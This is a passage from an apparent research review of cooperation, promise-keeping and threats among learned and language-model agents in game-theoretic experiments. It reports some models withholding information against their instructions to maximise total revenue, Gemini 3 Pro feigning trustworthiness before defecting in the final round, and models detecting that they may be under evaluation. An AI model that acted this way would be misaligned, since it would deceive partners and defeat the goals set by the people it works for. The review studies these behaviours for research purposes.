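In theory, any weight above 1/4 is enough to make an agent exploitable in this way. The experimental results for smaller differences are less clear. When one agent had θ = 1/4 and its partner had a θ of about 2.3, mutual cooperation occurred in 49 per cent of rounds in one of Albarracin and colleagues' analyses and in about 2 per cent in another. The lower figure fits the theory better, because a partner that nearly always cooperates should tempt any agent with a weight below 2/3 to defect.

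Unequal weights were less of a problem in Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunts than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish agent does best to hunt when its partner hunts but to defect when its partner cooperates. Making an agent's concern for its partner depend on how the partner behaves could protect the caring agent. Albarracin and colleagues propose this but have not built it.

Albarracin and colleagues found that looking further ahead can help an agent cooperate with a partner that responds to its behaviour. Against tit-for-tat, a program that copies the other player's previous move, an agent with θ = 0.43 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it considered only the current round and 95 per cent when it planned two rounds at once. When two of their own agents played each other, looking ahead slightly reduced cooperation at middle weights, because cooperating in one round did little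 to make the other agent cooperate in the next.

### Do middle weights do worse than none?

None of these studies reports a middle range of weights that does worse than a weight of zero, although this can happen according to the second view. But the experiments were unlikely to reveal such a range. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested only weights of 0 and 1. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights for each game before their final runs, which would tend to remove harmful ones. Albarracin and colleagues tested many weights, but mainly in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, where selfish agents both defect and no other outcome has a lower total payoff.

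The experiments that varied weights in Cleanup come closer to testing this. Xu and colleagues found a lower total at θ = 0.2 than at 0.7, but they give no figure for θ = 0. Wei and colleagues varied θ from about 0.1 to 9 and found that agents cleaned more as θ increased. The rewards and the work became much less equal only at the highest weights.

Inequality-averse agents sometimes earned less than selfish ones. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues' inequality-averse learners with access to true rewards ended with a total of −1,935. They nearly stopped harvesting, or they fired at one another with a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a similar game, inequality-averse pairs earned 0.43 per step and selfish pairs earned 0.49. But an inequality-averse agent puts negative weight on the other agent's payoff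 when it is behind, so the fighting in Commons Harvest looks more like a result of spite than of partial concern.

### What a policy does with unfamiliar partners

The formal models assume that an agent with θ = 1/2 gives half weight to the other agent's payoff, whichever agent it meets. Training on mixed rewards does not guarantee this. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, for example, agents use their estimates of others' rewards only to update their policies. After training, each policy responds to what the agent observes and may contain no estimate of how well other agents are doing.

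An agent's behaviour with its training partner may reveal little about the reward that produced it. A selfish learner that happens to reach the good equilibrium in a stag hunt will hunt stag every time, just as one that values its partner's payoff will. To tell them apart, a tester would have to put each agent in situations where its interests and its partner's diverge.

The division of labour in Cleanup could cause problems when agents change partners. In all ten of Wei and colleagues' runs with equal weights, one agent became the cleaner and the other ate the apples. If somebody paired the eaters from two different runs, neither would be in the habit of cleaning, so the apples would probably stop growing, even though both agents had trained on rewards that counted a partner's apples as much as their own.

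None of these studies tests its trained agents with partners from outside their training. Albarracin and colleagues paired their agents with several fixed programs, but their agents apply their weight directly each time they choose, so there is no gap between a training reward and a learned policy.

Agents could adapt to new partners by continuing to learn, but they would need to observe or estimate the new partners' rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent estimates others' rewards by assuming that they value things as it does. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others did, those two still ate only about as many as the others. Agents that saw the true rewards did no better at directing apples to those who valued them most.

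### An experiment to separate the first two views

A decisive experiment would vary the weight θ in small steps from 0 to 1 in games where middle weights should lower the total payoff. In the lending game, for example, the total should be 13 for selfish learners, 11 when θ is between 1/3 and 5/9, and 15 above that range. If learners with middle weights kept the total at 13 or more, that would be good evidence that the danger matters less for learned agents than for ideal ones.

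The totals must be calculated from the agents' own payoffs, before these are mixed with other agents' payoffs. For example, Mehta and Shah's welfare figures fall from 22.7 with no guilt penalty to 18.4 with the largest one, but they appear to include the penalty itself, so they cannot be used to tell how much the agents' actual payoffs fell, if at all.

The experiment should also vary the learners' starting points. In the exam game, even a learner with θ = 1 drifts towards the idle equilibrium only while its partner studies less than a quarter of the time. Learners that start at 50 per cent would therefore probably end up studying. If the starting points were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, both learners would start below a quarter in only one run out of 16. So although the idle equilibrium exists, learners might rarely reach it in practice.

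Finally, the experimenter should test agents with both their training partners and strangers. In the two-car game with θ above 1/3, cars that train together should learn to take different roads, for a total of 8. Suppose half the trained cars always take the motorway and half always take the beachfront. If the experimenter pairs cars from different runs at random, they take different roads half the time, both take the motorway a quarter of the time, and both take the beachfront a quarter of the time, for an average total of 5.5. Selfish cars always take the motorway, for a total of 6 with any selfish partner. Valuing each other's payoffs would therefore raise the total from 6 to 8 among training partners but lower it to 5.5 among strangers.

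## Do language-model agents coordinate, keep promises and carry out threats?

Unlike a reinforcement learner trained on mixed rewards, a language model usually has no weight θ in its objective, so researchers have to watch it play to learn how it treats other agents. Results are easiest to interpret in games where the agents have no conflict of interest, because a failure there can't result from hard bargaining.

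### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten agents, all copies of one language model, in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The agents start with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending is free, the sender keeps its own copy, and a public directory shows who holds what. A task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent has instructions in its prompt to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

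An agent that follows this instruction has θ = 1, and at any weight above zero it should send whatever the others ask for. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of the 204 tasks completed by a simple program that always asks, sends and submits. In the last two columns, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange, either making every request for the agents or answering every request truthfully.

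| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. A model's rating on a public leaderboard barely predicted its result, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

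Every task in this game needs four pieces, so even a little withholding greatly reduces performance. The o3 agents answered about 60 per cent of requests. If four other agents each answer with that probability, all four pieces arrive after the first request only 13 per cent of the time.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail because they withhold information. All three do very well when the system answers requests for them and very badly when it only makes the requests for them. The private notes that agents write before they act also support this conclusion for o3. A keyword search found talk of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first in 39 per cent of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Withholding information is a recognisable strategy for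 a selfish agent, which might hope to get something in return for each piece, but it makes no sense for an agent that wants the highest total.

Withholding explains o3-mini's results much less well. Its agents answered 95 per cent of requests when they did everything themselves, and only 0.1 per cent of their notes contained deliberate withholding. Automating the requests cut their output to about a third, which would be surprising if the problem was unwillingness to share. They also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they already had all the information, which withholding can't explain. A simpler possibility is that the agents were overwhelmed by requests. The automated system asks every listed holder for every missing piece, so each agent faces about seven requests a round at the start and more as copies spread. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern, though 8 per cent of its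 notes also contain some bargaining.

The remedies don't divide the models into clear groups either. Yadav and colleagues tried three: stating the best policy in the prompt (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once), paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, and hiding the other agents' earnings, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, as one would expect if o3 gave its own revenue more weight than the instruction allows. But spelling out the policy, which changed nobody's payoffs, also raised o3's output by 83 per cent. GPT-5-mini, which supposedly lacked willingness rather than skill, gained more from the explicit policy (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent). Hiding information helped GPT-4.1-mini most, although from a very low base, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output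 by 15 per cent. This change also removed the agents' notes, so it is hard to tell whether less rivalry or a shorter prompt was responsible.

Adding agents made coordination harder. When the group grew from ten agents to 20, the ideal program completed nearly twice as many tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 completed no more than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 293 tasks, up from 161, but failed to submit about a quarter of the tasks it could have finished, which it had almost never done with ten agents.

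### One choice against a copy of itself

Most strategic problems involve some conflict or some doubt about the other side. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios with the structure of six simple games. GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios, starting from a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. In one of them, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The first version, from February 2026, had 2,009 scenarios, and the current one has 1,535. Each model answers once for each side, without communication, so in effect it plays a single round against a copy of itself.

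The models reached the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios. The rate depended heavily on the game.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
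| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In the coordination game, the agents only have to pick the same option. In the Battle of the Sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option. The figure for Chicken is somewhat inflated, because an outcome where one side gives way often has the same total payoff as mutual cooperation and then counts as a success.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes both average 47 per cent, but for different reasons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself 98 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. In the Battle of the Sexes, copies could score this low even if they cared a great deal about each other. If each copy independently picks its own favourite with probability *p*, they match with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a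 half. The average model therefore does about as well as a pair tossing coins. Claude Opus 4.5's 68 per cent is above that limit, so it must have used something in the stories to decide who should give way. GPT-5 Nano's 23 per cent is what would result if each copy insisted on its favourite 87 per cent of the time, or gave it up 87 per cent of the time.

Comparing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the stag hunt helps separate concern for a partner from trust in that partner. An agent that cares enough to cooperate in the dilemma should also hunt the stag, unless it doubts that its partner will. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 per cent of the dilemmas but reached the good outcome in only 31 per cent of the stag hunts, which suggests that it doubted its partner. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only 18 per cent of the dilemmas but reached the good outcome in 85 per cent of the stag hunts. It seems to trust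 its partner to hunt, but to exploit a partner when that pays. The stories and payoffs differ between the two games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The models' choices depended on how Cobben and colleagues presented a scenario. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was between 15 and 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. With the stories removed and only the payoffs left, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the stories, a model may cooperate for the sake of people whose interests aren't in the payoff table, such as the soldiers and civilians in a story about autonomous weapons. The change in the models' choices therefore doesn't necessarily show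 that they have no settled concern for the other side.

In the coordination game, models often relied on the order in which the prompt listed the options. Shuffling the order lowered their success by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Pick the first option" works as a convention between two copies that read the same prompt, but it fails when the other agent's prompt lists the options in a different order, much as the trained cars failed with unfamiliar partners.

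Pairing different models lowered the overall rate by 6 points. The most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop, as one would expect if their partners defected.

### Playing the same partner ten times

Research on repeated play usually starts from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-3 (released in 2020), GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) play a large set of two-by-two games against one another for ten rounds each. The models did best in games where both sides wanted the same outcome and, more surprisingly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, where each model was scored only on its own points. They did worse in games that require compromise.

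In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after its partner, a program, defected once and then always cooperated. This may have been self-interest rather than a grudge. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most against a partner that will cooperate regardless. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation in the third round, so its choices did depend on why it thought the partner had defected.

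People who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly tend to take turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so failed to match its partner every other round. Even a selfish agent should match a partner whose next move it can predict. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and from round 3 when it watched the game as an outsider, but it didn't use the prediction when choosing its own move. When it had to state a prediction before choosing, it alternated from round 6. The experiment limited GPT-4 to one-word answers, which left it no room to reason, so newer models that reason at length before answering may well not have this problem.

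*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) updates this work with 25 models and 38 games. Its main Prisoner's Dilemma has the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a known length of ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in pure coordination games.

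Most of the models that cooperate readily also retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84 and 0.3 per cent. These models punish readily, whereas agents that care about others should be slow to punish if concern weakens threats. In this game, an agent with a constant θ above 1/4 would cooperate even with a defector. The models behave more like agents whose concern depends on the partner's behaviour. Unusually, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent).

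Retaliation by defecting is a weak test of whether a model will carry out a threat, though. Defecting raises the retaliator's own payoff in the current round, so a model that only wants to avoid being exploited again would also defect.

The last round is more revealing, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time. That average includes games against programs that always defect, so the rate was probably higher with partners that had cooperated throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10. According to Affonso, its written reasoning refers to trust and reputation until the final round, then to strategy and defection. A partner that trusted Gemini 3 Pro's record and cooperated in round 10 would get 0 instead of 3. McKelvey and Palfrey's selfish players behave the same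 way, passing for a while to pose as altruists.

Affonso's estimates for single models are rough because he tested the strongest models only against fixed programs and only once per pairing. He also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's generations, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.4, a large model in the same dataset, cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation did still fall between the Mini models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

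### Announcements and contracts

An experiment can test whether agents keep promises only if they first say what they will do and can then do something else. If a model cooperates without having said it would, it hasn't kept a promise, because it never made one.

Cobben and colleagues tested six models on scenarios with added text describing one of five arrangements: non-binding messages between the sides, a contract that fixes their actions, the same contract with penalties, payments between the sides, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Each arrangement helped on average. The contract without penalties raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent, while the mediator raised it by 31.

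In Chicken, however, messages and plain contracts made the worst outcome, in which both sides drive straight on, more common. It occurred in 6 per cent of cases without any arrangement, 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Cobben and colleagues explain that a model often goes straight when told that the other side will swerve.

In a crash, both agents have broken a promise to swerve. The models also seem to have believed each other's promises, since they would presumably have swerved as often as before if they had ignored them. When the other car is certain to swerve, going straight is the best reply for any agent whose concern for the other falls below the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. A promise to swerve is therefore useful in Chicken when only one side makes it, but dangerous when both do, because each may go straight expecting the other to swerve.

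The contracts in this experiment also differed from those in the theory, where Christoffersen and colleagues assume that the agreed transfers happen automatically. Here a model read that a binding agreement existed but could still pick either action, so nothing in the game enforced the agreement. A developer who wants agents to honour agreements can't rely on a sentence in the prompt, at least for models like these six. The mediator probably did better because it told each side what to do, so neither had to guess, much as drawing lots did for the two cars.

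But the researchers wrote these promises on the models' behalf, and a model might treat a commitment made in its own words differently. Yadav and colleagues' agents wrote to one another freely, and some GPT-5-mini agents proposed swapping one piece of information for another. Counting how often the proposer delivered its half after receiving the other agent's would directly measure promise-keeping.

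The earlier gift game, in which B gives A 1 and A can hand back 2 of the 3 it makes, could test promise-keeping more precisely if it were run with and without a chance for A to promise repayment. An agent that acts only on a weight θ repays equally often in both versions. Any increase in repayment after a promise therefore measures how much A respects promises as such, while any increase in B's gifts measures how far B believes them. Comparing the two increases would show whether partners trust a model's promises too much or too little.

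### Punishing at a cost

The corresponding test for threats is whether an agent will punish at a loss to itself. Cobben and colleagues' scenarios have no separate option to punish, and retaliating in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the retaliator's own payoff in that round. In the ultimatum game, refusing a positive offer lowers the responder's payoff. If the proposer offers 2 out of 10, refusing loses the responder 2 and the proposer 8. An agent that puts a constant weight θ on the other's payoff therefore refuses only if θ is below −1/4. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, the responder refuses if α, its dislike of being behind, is above 1/3. A model that retaliates in the dilemma but accepts 2 out of 10 punishes only when punishing also raises its own payoff.

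The game should last a single round, because in a longer game a selfish responder may refuse early offers to get better ones later. It would also help to run a version in which a random draw sets the offer. A responder that refuses 2 from a proposer but accepts 2 from the draw is reacting to the proposer's conduct, while one that refuses both is reacting to the inequality itself.

Affonso's battery includes an ultimatum game, and his main findings from it concern the proposers. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of 40, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A proposer may offer half because it cares about the responder or because it expects the responder to refuse anything lower. Telling these motives apart requires comparing the offer with what the same model gives when the other side can't refuse. Yadav and colleagues cite a study of language models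 by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which the option of costly punishment had mixed effects on cooperation.

### What people want from an agent acting for them

Whether an agent should refuse a low offer depends partly on the views of the person it represents and the people it deals with. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various decisions are when a person makes them and when a language model makes them on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings reflect what people take the shared norm to be.

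The British sample rated ways of splitting £10 when the other side has no say. An equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model chose it. But people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model chose them. The gap was widest when the other side got half or slightly less. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving away £4 scored 0.21 lower for a model than for a person.

In the ultimatum game, the American sample found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. They also found it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half if a model had made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a model that moves first to be neither stingy nor too generous, and don't object to a model enforcing fairness when it moves second.

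The first conclusion is better supported for stinginess than for generosity. People rated even an equal split lower when a model made it, so part of the effect may be a general dislike of machines dividing money. The evidence that people object to generosity is indirect. When the model alone decided the split, people did not rate it significantly lower than a person for giving away £8, £9 or the whole £10. They objected only when the other side could refuse. Still, a principal could reasonably object to too much generosity. The buyer's agent with θ = 2/3 is too generous in this sense, since it would pay up to 180 for a machine worth 100 to its user.

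People rate an agent highest when it splits equally and refuses low offers, but no constant weight θ on the other agent's payoff produces this conduct. An agent that alone decides the split keeps everything if θ is below 1 and gives everything away if θ is above 1. To act as people prefer, it needs something like the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt describe. Such an agent would also make credible threats, and on this evidence the public would let it carry them out.

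People's judgments about what is appropriate may differ from their behavior. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people thought it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but earlier experiments they cite found that people refuse low offers more often when an AI makes them. A model that makes offers on someone's behalf may therefore need to offer more than that person would.

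### Telling the causes of failure apart

When two agents miss a good outcome, one of them may care too little about the other, misjudge what the other will do, or fail to work out what its own aims and beliefs imply. Each fault needs a different remedy, though all three often lead to the same outcome.

Suppose a model defects in a single round of the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. The experimenter can first run the game in turns, so that the model sees that its partner has already cooperated. Any agent with θ of at least 1/3 should then cooperate. If the model does, it probably defected originally because it doubted that its partner would cooperate.

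If it still defects, the experimenter can tell it to maximise the sum of both payoffs, which is the same as acting as if θ were 1. Cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 4. If the model switches to cooperation, it understood the game but had given the other player's payoff too little weight. If it still defects, it has either miscalculated or ignored the instruction, and asking it for the two totals will show which.

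A model's doubt about its partner may or may not be justified. To check, the experimenter can ask the model how likely the partner is to cooperate and compare the answer with how often such partners cooperate. At θ = 1/2, defecting is the right choice if the partner's probability of cooperating is below two thirds. If the model answers 40 per cent when the true rate is 90, its estimate is wrong, and better information or an exchange of messages could correct it. If it answers 90 per cent and defects anyway, it is not acting on its own estimate. GPT-4 had the same problem in the Battle of the Sexes. The question should come after the choice or in a separate run, because Akata and colleagues found that asking for a prediction first changes the model's choices.

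In Chicken, the models that crashed after receiving assurances pass the test of belief and probably the test of reasoning. They expected the other side to swerve and chose the action with the highest payoff against a swerving car. Telling them to maximise the total payoff would show whether more concern for the other side would have made them keep their word. This works only in scenarios where the total is strictly higher when both sides swerve than when only one does. If the totals are equal, even an agent that values the other's payoff as much as its own has no reason to prefer mutual swerving.

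The costless-helping game should also be tested for the effect of workload. The o3-mini agents had the right instruction and a public directory, and they almost never talked about withholding, but they still did badly when many requests arrived. An experimenter could give them the same requests a few at a time. If they then answered every request and submitted their finished tasks, they would need a better queue rather than a bonus for sharing or training in concern for others.

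## Do language models have a stable weight on others' payoffs?

An experimenter can find out why a model failed in one game by letting it see its partner's move, or by telling it to maximise the joint total. Applying the answer to other games requires assuming that the model's weight θ on the other agent's payoff stays the same across situations, as it does in the formal models.

A stable θ would not change if a game were reworded with the same payoffs. It would be the same whether the model was buying or selling, and whether the game was a public goods game or a Prisoner's Dilemma. It would also be the same towards every partner, or differ between partners according to a fixed rule. The most demanding requirement is that it predict choices the model has not yet made, because an estimate can fit the choices it came from and fail to predict any others.

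Suppose a model will give up 4 so that another agent gets 10, but will not give up 6. Its θ is then between 0.4 and 0.6. Now let the same model buy the machine that is worth 100 to its user and costs the seller 60. If θ is stable, the highest price the model accepts should be between 127 and 160. If it won't pay more than 100, it is acting as a selfish agent in that role, despite its earlier choices.

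### Simple choices and games give different weights

Researchers often measure what language models value with elicitation tasks, which are simple choices outside any strategic game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether the results carry over to games. They assume that a model ranks outcomes by

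utility = *m* × [(1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff] − *e* × payoff gap + *v* × environmental benefit

where *m*, *e* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. When *e* is close to zero, θ is α/(1 − α).

A model could have these preferences and still choose badly, so Abels and colleagues estimate its errors from the same choices. It may discount or ignore later rounds, repeat its last action, occasionally choose at random, or pick an action that is only slightly worse than the best one. Without these error estimates, a model that contributed too little because it overlooked later rounds would look selfish.

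The study tested three models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. The models made 220 choices across 15 elicitation instruments, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving up tokens for an environmental cause. They also played three games, each in 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. In the public goods game, each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor and gives the partner something. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a stock that collapses if they take too much. The partner was always a program, and the prompt described its rule, so the models did not have to guess what it would do.

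The public goods game separates different weights well. In the last round, with equal returns and no environmental stakes, contributing is worthwhile if θ is at least

(1 − return to self)/(return to partner)

which ranges from about 0.03 to 0.9 across the scenarios. An agent with θ = 1 should always contribute everything, and a selfish one should contribute nothing.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other's payoff about as much weight as their own in the elicitation tasks (θ of about 1), but almost no weight in all three games (θ close to 0). They also gave the environment less weight in the games. The payoff gap mattered little in either setting.

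Abels and colleagues used the elicited weights to predict choices in final rounds, where there is no future to plan for. Every model earned more for itself in every game than the weights predicted, so poor planning does not explain the difference. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in the public goods game.

A tester who relied on elicitation tasks would therefore have expected these models to be far more generous in the games than they were. Still, the estimates of θ are similar across the three games, which is some evidence of stability. The gap may arise because the recipient in an elicitation task is passive, whereas a partner in a game acts and earns its own tokens. A model with a fixed rule for adjusting its concern to its partner's behavior could treat the two differently. The estimates pool generous and stingy partners, so they cannot show whether this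 happened.

### Instructions make the weights more consistent

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, which were short descriptions of what to value. The personas combined concern for money, equality or inequality, and the environment, with α set at 0, 1/2 or 1. One persona described caring about nothing, so only 23 had definite targets.

The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. Personas with an intended α of 0 had an average estimated weight of 0.05 in the games, and those with an intended α of 1 averaged 0.93.

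The personas' choices reflected differences of degree less well. Personas that should have given money a third of the total weight gave it 0.47 on average in the games, and those that should have given it half gave it 0.48. The weights still varied between games. The persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

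The three values of α in these personas correspond to a θ of 0, a θ of 1, and caring only about the partner's payoff. None sets θ between 0 and 1, the range that matters most for the second view, that partial concern creates new coordination problems. Since the models barely distinguished a third from a half on money, a developer cannot assume that telling a model to give the other side half weight will produce θ = 1/2.

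Abels and colleagues fitted their model of preferences and errors to one game and used it unchanged to predict another. They compared its predictions with those of an ideal planner that acted on the persona's intended preferences. The fitted model was at least as accurate as the planner in most cases, and always more accurate when predicting the collective-risk dilemma. For predicting either of the other two games, fitting the model to the collective-risk dilemma worked better than fitting it to the remaining game, for all three language models and on all six measures. The model did worst when it was fitted to the common-pool dilemma and used to predict the public goods game, where its predicted outcomes were further from the real ones than the planner's were.

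So something carries over between games, but it may not be the model's own preference. The prompt included the same persona both times, and the transferred estimates included error rates and the tendency to repeat actions. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona and each game, so they did not test stability across wordings.

### One generous act, several motives

Even a correct prediction may not reveal why a model cooperates. Suppose a model gives up 1 credit so that another gets 3. It may value the other's gain for its own sake, with θ of at least 1/3, or it may expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or think that the other will spend the credits on a goal they share. Perrault and Wilder (2026) took up this problem in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* after incidents in which AI agents acted together in unwanted ways. They point out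 that these motives lead to different behaviour in other situations. An agent that values a copy's success for its own sake will still help when their rewards conflict, but one that helps because copies share its goals will stop helping.

They propose several ways to tell such motives apart. An experimenter can change something that matters only to a strategic agent, such as whether future partners will learn of the decision. If the model is more generous when future partners will find out, some of its generosity is strategic. The experimenter can also let the model give its partner something with little lasting use, such as preferred tasks. Models tend to prefer some kinds of task to others, but a partner that receives its favourite tasks gains no resources for later. A model that gives up its own preferred tasks in a single encounter is therefore probably not helping its partner in order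 to benefit later.

Another approach is to change how the prompt describes the partner. If the model treats two partners differently even though their descriptions make them equally useful to it, the difference must come from concern for the partner. Equal treatment would not show which motive the model has, since it may care equally about both partners. If the descriptions make one partner more useful, equal treatment is evidence against a strategic motive, but unequal treatment could come from either strategy or concern.

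Perrault and Wilder tried these designs on three recent models in a fictional setting. Each model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and it shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The partner might be a "continuation" or "fork" that shares the model's whole context so far, or it might be a more distant model. The table summarises how much the models valued their partners' credits and tasks.

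| Model | Partner will not learn of the decision | Future partners will see the decision | Model is told that average credits over many runs measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Equal weight on credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, less for others | More generous | Much less generous |
| GLM 5.3 | Some concern for every partner | More generous to distant partners | Less generous to every partner |
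| Claude Fable 5.1 | Equal weight on credits for nearly every partner | Little change | Favours its own copies |

By these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 have mixed motives, since both became more generous when others could see. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to cooperate mostly for non-strategic reasons. It usually let itself shut down to keep a partner running, and it nearly always took tasks it liked less so that its partner could have better ones. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent spare credits on video games.

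GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could have 10,000 more credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Since the two are equally useful, Perrault and Wilder treat this difference as evidence of non-strategic concern. But it is also evidence against a stable weight, because changing one word changed how much the model would give up. If a model regards its continuation as itself, the credits are part of its own payoff, so it isn't being altruistic, and the formula for θ no longer clearly separates its own payoff from another's.

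Perrault and Wilder warn that the framing of a task, and the role it suggests to the model, can change behaviour dramatically, so they doubt that any one set of results will predict what current models do elsewhere. For example, their last condition kept the same credits and partners but gave the models a measure of success, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much more self-interested. The models' preferences may have changed, or they may simply have obeyed what looked like a new instruction.

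A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may also affect its choices. In the first condition, 19 per cent of GLM 5.3's sampled answers and 4 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's mentioned that the model might be in an evaluation or simulation. Only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 400 answers across all conditions did. But when Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation, fewer than half of GLM 5.3's answers referred to it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model has not noticed. Some large shifts in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also hardly appeared in its reasoning summaries, so the summaries could not replace the choices as evidence.

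### Steady behaviour without a steady weight

Other experiments have found more regular behaviour. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), eight models played a six-move centipede game, where players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing sum or pass. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and share the sum equally in the other. The models answered without reasoning first. Some prompts asked them to choose as a participant, and others asked them to predict what a human participant would choose.

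The models differed widely from one another, but each behaved much the same across prompts and endings. Gemma 4 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano took the money at nearly every opportunity. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split. Its successor, GPT-5.4, came out less than six months later but always took the money from the third decision onwards.

The weights behind these choices are harder to infer. If an agent expects its partner to take at the next turn, it needs a θ of at least 0.2 to pass at the first decision, 0.43 at the second and 0.56 at the third. GPT-5.4's behaviour therefore roughly fits a θ of 0.5, but it also fits a θ of 0 if the model expects its partner to pass early in the game and take later.

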